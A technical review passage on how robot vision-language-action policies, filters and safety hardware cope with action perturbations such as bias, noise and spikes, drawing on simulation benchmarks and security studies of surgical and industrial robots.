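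Zhang and colleagues trained a VLA by trial and error in the simulator. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting situation while random noise disturbs its images and executed actions. Each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes its actions more likely if it scored above the average of the other attempts. One penalty discourages strong reactions to small image changes, and a second discourages large changes in the policy's average action from one training update to the next. Zhang and colleagues call the second penalty "smoothness", but it steadies the training rather than the arm's movement.

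Across the three levels of Gaussian action noise, the trained policy averaged 54.8%, compared with 53.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best model trained only by imitation. With 2,000 episodes per level, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. RIPT-VLA, an online method that trains on success alone, averaged 50.5%, so online training by itself doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise.

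The gain was much larger when the image was rotated and the action noise was 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.5% of these episodes, and the version of Zhang and colleagues' method that adapts the noise level during training completed 82.1%. Most of the difference came from the long tasks, where success rose from 40.8% to 77.6%.

Training can probably do less against zero-mean noise than against any other action perturbation, because the policy cannot predict the next offset from the last. Zhang and colleagues did not test a bias, spikes or flips. A bias would be the more informative test, since Guo and colleagues obtained their largest gain against a bias without any training on it.

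### Noise while the demonstrator is steering

DART, by Laskey and colleagues, and a later version by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add noise to the demonstrator's commands. Like the fine-tuning on walking robots, this pairs the intended action with the result of the altered one, but it needs no reward. The demonstrator also shows the right correction immediately, so the policy doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

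To prepare a policy for a constant bias, it might be better to keep one offset throughout each demonstration, and change its direction between demonstrations, than to add noise at each step. A small steady offset moves the arm as far off course as much stronger per-step noise, and the arm is easier to steer.

Recordings of failed attempts are a poor substitute for recorded corrections. In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) cut random and failed movements into segments and relabelled each with an instruction describing what the arm actually did. They point out that relabelling cannot create a correction that nobody recorded, but it did reduce one failure that makes action errors worse. After the gripper closed on nothing, an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 went wrong in 82% of trials, typically by lifting as if it held the object. A policy that does this won't try again after a spike makes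 it miss. Adding the relabelled segments lowered the failure rate to 44%.

### Programs that look again before each move

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned policy with a control program that a language model writes, runs in the simulator and revises after examining the failures. The faults come from *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that alters the robot's hardware but not its tasks. Two of its faults change the executed action. One scales every command up or down by 5% to 50%, and the other rotates the direction of every movement by 2 to 25 degrees about the vertical axis.

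The programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 locate the object again before each move. They averaged 90% success under the seven medium-strength faults that leave the main camera in place. Those faults include worn gripper pads and a shifted robot base as well as the two action faults. Success fell to 9% when the main camera moved, because the programs rely on its position to convert pixels into distances.

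Looking again after each move works well against a rotated direction. If the rotation is 10 degrees, a 20-centimetre move ends 3.5 centimetres from the target. The next move covers only that remaining distance and ends 0.6 centimetres away, and the third ends about a millimetre away. The error from a scaling fault shrinks in the same way because it is a fixed share of each move. The error from a constant bias does not depend on the length of the move, so a slow final approach still drifts.

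The language model's programs did better still, succeeding in 96.7% of tests, when it had an hour per task to practice under a fault it had not been told about. The repairs carried over poorly to other faults. Programs repaired for a single fault were tested on the others and compared with programs developed without hardware faults. The repaired programs scored 2.2 points higher for Claude Opus 5, 10.1 points higher for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 10.0 points lower for Kimi-k3.

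### Cancelling a constant offset during the task

Software outside the policy can also correct a measured fault without retraining, by applying the fault's inverse to each command. *LIBERO-RIG* does this to check that its tasks remain solvable, rotating each recorded command backwards by the angle of the fault and replaying the demonstration. Clipping limits the method. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the software has to double every command, which it can do only for commands up to 0.5.

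If the offset is unknown, the software can estimate it from the arm's movement. Let $d_t$ be the measured displacement at step $t$ minus the command the software sent, in the same units. The estimate $\hat b$ is a running average,

$$\hat b_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\hat b_t + \gamma\, d_t ,$$

and the software sends $a_t - \hat b_t$ instead of $a_t$. This estimate always equals $\gamma$ times the difference between the distance the arm has travelled and the distance the policy has commanded. It therefore supplies the sum of past errors that a policy without memory lacks, which control engineers call integral correction.

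The table shows the one-axis model's predictions for a policy that removes 2% of its error per step, with $\gamma=0.2$ and 1.1 centimetres of travel per command unit.

| Perturbation | Settled error without the estimate | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias, 0.03 | 1.7 cm | at most 0.13 cm, then falling to zero |
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 1.7 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Spikes of size 1, up or down, $p=0.05$ | 1.2 cm | 0.4 cm |

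In theory, this simple loop removes far more error than any of the retraining methods seem to. But that prediction ignores the lag between a command and its full effect. The software needs a model of the arm's normal response, or it will mistake the lag for a fault.

Contact causes another problem. If the gripper presses on the table with a command of 0.1 and can't move, the estimate grows by 0.02 per step, so after one second the software has added 0.4 to the downward command. The software should limit the estimate or freeze it during contact.

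The software, like a monitor that looks for action perturbations, must read the policy's command before the fault alters it and the arm's true position afterwards. If it reads the altered command, the estimate stays at zero. False position readings would make the software push the arm off course. Tan and colleagues also mention a gap known from control theory, which is that attacks on the motors can go unnoticed if they change faster than the sensors take readings.

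Real faults are seldom constant. Lee, Baek and colleagues simulate gear play that triples during an episode, to 0.013 radians in some joints. That much play in a joint half a metre from the gripper moves the gripper by about 6.5 millimetres, and the error changes sign when the joint reverses. With $\gamma=0.2$, the estimate takes about ten steps to adapt after each reversal.

A neural network can learn more complicated corrections. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a network that corrects for stiff joints and joints with a restricted range. The network adds a correction to the three displacement components, and the result is clipped to the permitted range. Rotation and the gripper command are left unchanged, so the network can't cancel a twist of the wrist or stop the fingers from opening.

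### Filtering out spikes

Averaging consecutive commands doesn't remove a spike when actions are displacements. A spike of size 1, averaged over five steps, becomes five offsets of 0.2, and the arm ends up just as far off course.

A limit on how much the command may change per step works better. With a limit of 0.2, a downward spike of size 1 moves the arm only 0.2 units off. But the limit also delays the policy's own changes of direction. If the policy switches from 0.8 to −0.2, the executed command takes five steps to reach −0.2, and the arm overshoots by 2 units, or about 2.2 centimetres.

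A median filter avoids most of this overshoot. It sends the middle value of the last three commands, which removes an isolated spike completely but delays changes in the policy's commands by one step. If each command has a 0.05 probability of a spike, with up and down equally likely, a spike gets through in about 0.4% of steps, when at least two of the three commands spike in the same direction. The filter also stops a single false "open" command from reaching the fingers. It does not remove a bias, which shifts all three values equally.

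To remove a spike, a filter has to sit between the fault and the controller. If it sits before the fault, it receives only clean commands, and the spike enters after it. When the spike arises in the motor itself, no software stage comes after it, so the offset estimate can only bring the arm back once it has been displaced. With $\gamma=0.2$, about a tenth of the displacement remains after ten steps, or half a second.

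## Physical robots, real faults and intrusions

Guo and colleagues also tested disturbances on a real robot, a Fairino FR5 arm with an electric gripper, a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The four tasks were picking up a blue bowl from a blue plate, doing the same with randomly chosen colours, putting bread on a plate, and setting a green cup beside a green plate. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations per task, every model succeeded in every undisturbed trial.

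The team then disturbed the actions, the images, the instructions and the surroundings in turn, running ten trials per task for each. To disturb the actions, they altered the motor calibration and added interference to the serial communication. They left out external forces, which could have damaged the arm.

When its actions were disturbed, the original π0 swung widely around the target. The gripper missed the bowl or occasionally knocked it over, and in some trials small errors accumulated into a drift. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to demonstrations that seldom show a recovery, which agrees with the theory of distribution shift. Their retrained model still shook slightly but usually finished the task.

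### Pooled results from small samples

Over all four tasks, the retrained model's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. This matches 105 extra successes in 160 trials, so the figure pools all four kinds of disturbance. All 105 could have come from the 120 trials that disturbed images, instructions or surroundings rather than actions. In simulation, the same training raised success in the action tests by only about 9 points.

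Guo and colleagues repeated the blue-bowl trials with more demonstrations. These results are also pooled, since ten action trials can't produce a rate of 37.5%. The table gives the counts that fit the published percentages.

| Demonstrations | π0 | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 92.5% (37 of 40) |
| 50 | 60.0% (24 of 40) | 92.5% (37 of 40) |
| 100 | 65.0% (26 of 40) | 95.0% (38 of 40) |

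With 25 demonstrations, the retrained model failed only three times in total, so it must have completed at least seven of its ten action trials. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%. π0 failed 25 times, which could include all ten action trials or none of them, so the pooled results set no useful limit on its success rate in those trials.

The gap between the two models at 25 demonstrations is too large to be due to chance. π0's results at 50 and 100 demonstrations differ by two trials, which could easily be chance, so the claim that π0 "plateaus" at 65% has little support. Going from 25 to 100 demonstrations probably did help π0, with 11 more successes in 40 trials.

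Missing details about the faults, more than sample size, make these trials hard to compare with the simulations. Guo and colleagues give neither the size of the calibration error nor the share of messages that the interference affected, so the arm's failures can't be matched to a bias of 0.03 or a spike probability of 0.05. The pooled results also don't separate the effects of the two faults.

### Which faults could produce a constant bias

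Guo and colleagues offer no measurements from worn or faulty arms to support the physical causes they assign to each perturbation.

A misaligned joint zero point, one of their causes of constant bias, doesn't closely match a constant bias if the actions are displacements. Suppose the joint at the arm's base is off by 1 degree. Every movement is then rotated by 1 degree, so a 10-centimetre move ends 1.7 millimetres to one side. A command of zero still produces no movement, and the error shrinks as the moves get shorter. The fault behaves like the rotated directions in LIBERO-RIG, and a program can correct for those by locating the object again before each move.

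The match is better if the policy commands target positions. At a reach of 60 centimetres, a 1-degree error at the base puts the gripper about 1 centimetre from every target, and this offset does not grow during the episode.

In LIBERO, a closer physical counterpart would be an error in gravity compensation, the torque a controller adds to hold up the arm's own weight. If this torque is slightly too small, the arm sinks. LIBERO's controller sets each new target from the arm's current position, so it never makes up the lost height.

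The controller's stiffness gives the size of the equivalent error. A bias of 0.03 puts the target 1.5 millimetres away, which the controller turns into an acceleration of

$$150 \times 0.0015 = 0.225 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

or 2.3% of gravity. Any unmodelled force that causes the same acceleration causes the same drift. If the arm responds at the gripper like a 4-kilogram mass (an illustrative figure), the force is 0.9 newtons, roughly the weight of a 90-gram object missing from the controller's model.

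So a bias of this size is physically plausible, at least downward. Gravity would not also push the arm sideways, twist the wrist and shift the gripper command, as the simulated bias does. A controller that adds up past errors against a fixed target would cancel the sag.

### Spikes and flips are too frequent for a working link

At a probability of 0.05 per component and 20 commands a second, the simulated faults corrupt seven values a second on average. Loose wiring might briefly cause faults this often, but an operator would probably not leave the arm running.

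The idea that flipped bits cause extreme values also has a problem. Suppose the commands travel as ordinary 32-bit numbers, and interference flips one bit of the value 0.4:

| Bits that could flip | Effect on 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | becomes 1 after clipping |
| 1 | becomes −0.4 |
| 5 | shrinks to 0.025 or less |
| 1 | becomes 0.2 |
| 23 | changes by at most 0.125 |

Only one bit error in sixteen produces an extreme value, and no single flipped bit turns 0.4 into −1. For 5% of such components to become extreme, the link would have to corrupt about 2.5% of its bits. A command of seven numbers has 224 bits, so at that rate fewer than one command in 200 would arrive intact, and even simple error checking would discard nearly all of them.

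Interference on a checked link should therefore cause missing or late commands more often than false ones. This fits Guo and colleagues' account of the FR5 failures, which mentions communication jitter and actuator delays. The delay and dropout tests in LIBERO-MOR may model this fault better than random flips do.

A wiring or configuration mistake that reverses an axis affects every command until someone corrects it, so random flips in 5% of components don't test for it.

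### Altered commands on a surgical robot

In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how altered commands affect RAVEN II, a research robot with two cable-driven arms that a surgeon steers from a console. Every millisecond, the robot's software converts the requested movement into joint positions and then into motor torques. The researchers altered either the requested movement or the torques. Altering the requested movement corresponds to an action-level perturbation, because the feedback loop then drives the arms toward the false request. A false torque enters after the feedback calculation, so the loop can correct its effect in the following cycles.

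In simulation, small torque errors had no effect on the robot unless they lasted longer than 64 milliseconds. Errors of 2 to 4 milliseconds made the motor speed jump, but the feedback loop corrected the speed before the arm's position changed. Larger errors that lasted longer moved the arm.

A one-step spike in LIBERO changes the target, so it may still cause harm even though a step lasts only 50 milliseconds, less than the 64-millisecond figure.

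Alemzadeh and colleagues put random values into the physical robot's motor commands. The arms jumped abruptly, and the robot's software and hardware went into an emergency stop. In a few cases, the stop came too late to keep the jump from breaking the robot's cables. Without a count of attempts, we can't tell how often such damage would happen.

The built-in checks compare each motor command with fixed limits before sending it. Alemzadeh and colleagues added a detector that predicts the movement each command would cause. It is designed to block jumps of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. They tested both the checks and the detector in 1,925 simulated runs with altered movement requests and 1,361 with altered torques.

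| | Built-in checks | Predictive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altered requests: harmful cases caught | 53.3% | 89.8% |
| Altered requests: false-alarm rate | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Altered torques: harmful cases caught | 81.0% | 99.8% |
| Altered torques: false-alarm rate | 4.6% | 11.8% |

The built-in checks missed nearly half of the harmful movement requests. A false request can produce torques that each stay within the limits but together move the arm to the wrong place. When the checks did catch a jump, it had already affected the robot.

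The predictive detector did better, but it also stopped more harmless runs. The published accuracy figures imply that, among runs with altered requests, about a fifth were harmful and nearly four in ten of the detector's alarms were false. Stopping an operation midway unnecessarily is also risky.

In a University of Washington experiment reported by Medical Design Briefs, participants steered a surgical robot to move rubber blocks between pegs while researchers altered the commands on their way to the robot. The changes made the blocks hard to grasp, and the researchers could also override the operator completely. Even people who could watch the arm and try to correct it evidently could not compensate well enough. In earlier tests on RAVEN II that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, altered commands required too much motor current, and the safety software stopped the robot before it could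 do harm.

Accidents also cause unintended movements. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite reports to the US Food and Drug Administration in which surgical instruments moved unexpectedly after mechanical faults, electrical faults or human error, and tore or perforated tissue. These reports show that the hazard is real, but building a fault model would also require data on how large the wrong commands were and how often they occurred.

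### A two-millimetre error on an industrial arm

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, altered how an ABB IRB 140 arm executed its commands by halving the first joint's proportional gain, which determines how strongly the motor responds to a position error. During a programmed straight movement, the arm's path then deviated from the normal one by less than 2 millimetres.

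An error of this size can ruin a precisely machined part. It would rarely matter in a LIBERO grasp with 1.5 centimetres of clearance on either side, and a policy with cameras could correct part of it. The result comes from one movement with one altered setting, so it shows that the fault is possible but not how the error varies with speed, load or posture.

Quarta and colleagues also prepared false calibration values, which would have been a much closer match to the FR5 trials. Such values give the controller a wrong reading of the joint's position, so the motor moves to correct an error that doesn't exist. They never ran the arm with these values because doing so could have permanently damaged it. They showed the altered files to a technician who normally operates the robot, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. This informed judgement provides no measured displacement to compare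 with a simulated bias.

### Later demonstrations and reports

Public demonstrations of tampering usually aim for conspicuous effects. SecurityWeek reported on a video by the security firm IOActive in which an attacker disabled a collaborative robot's safety features and made its arm act "crazy". The manufacturer Rethink Robotics had already fixed the flaws in its products, but Universal Robots had not. Universal Robots told Fortune (2017) that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification". But certification against accidents doesn't establish resistance to tampering, and Quarta and colleagues found that the safety standards for industrial robots at the time didn't explicitly account for cyberattacks.

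Some recent reports describe security weaknesses but no altered movement. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* covers a 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5, the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score doesn't measure how far an arm would move. IOActive (2026) describes an exoskeleton that executes motor commands without checking who sent them. A small bias could matter more in an exoskeleton than in a table-top arm because it moves a person's body. IOActive also mentions a worker's death at an Alabama factory when an industrial robot restarted, but that was an accident.

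In a staged test in 2025, a hijacked humanoid robot walked up to a mannequin and struck it on the researchers' orders, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The researchers replaced the robot's goal, whereas an action-level perturbation disturbs a robot's movements without changing its goal.

None of these demonstrations resembles a bias of 0.03. An intruder with full control has little reason to use such a small bias, except to avoid notice. Quarta and colleagues consider that motive, since an attacker might want to introduce small defects into a factory's products. A staged demonstration is unlikely to include such an attack because the audience would see nothing unusual.

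### What safety hardware would catch

The ABB arm has a separate safety board, built mostly from relays and simple circuits, that blocks the robot when a dangerous condition occurs. Users can't reprogram the board. The handheld control unit has an emergency stop and a switch that the operator must keep pressed while moving the arm manually, and both are wired directly to the board.

These devices still depend partly on what the operator believes. Quarta and colleagues changed the control unit's display so that it showed the motors as off when they were on. The stop button still worked, but an operator who trusted the display would have had no reason to press it. Quarta and colleagues also sent a survey to 50 robotics experts, and 60% of the 20 who replied had customised the safety measures.

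The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* recommends that robots running AI models have safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as a physical brake and zones around people that the arm cannot enter. These protect people from violent movements, whatever the cause, but would not catch a small bias during a task. In LIBERO, a bias of 0.03 on all three axes moves the arm at only about 14 millimetres a second, within its intended work area.

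Speed limits have the same gap. The limit on RAVEN II corresponds to at least 50 centimetres a second. Simultaneous full commands on all three axes move LIBERO's arm at about 45 centimetres a second, so none of the simulated perturbations would push it past that limit. An industrial arm would have different limits, but they must also allow its normal working speed.

Stricter limits could catch the spikes, but the robot would then rarely finish its task. If a safety system had a one-in-ten chance of detecting each of the roughly 54 spikes in a short LIBERO episode, and stopped the arm whenever it detected one, fewer than 1% of episodes would run to the end. π0 completed about half of its episodes under spikes, but in a simulator that let the arm continue after every spike.
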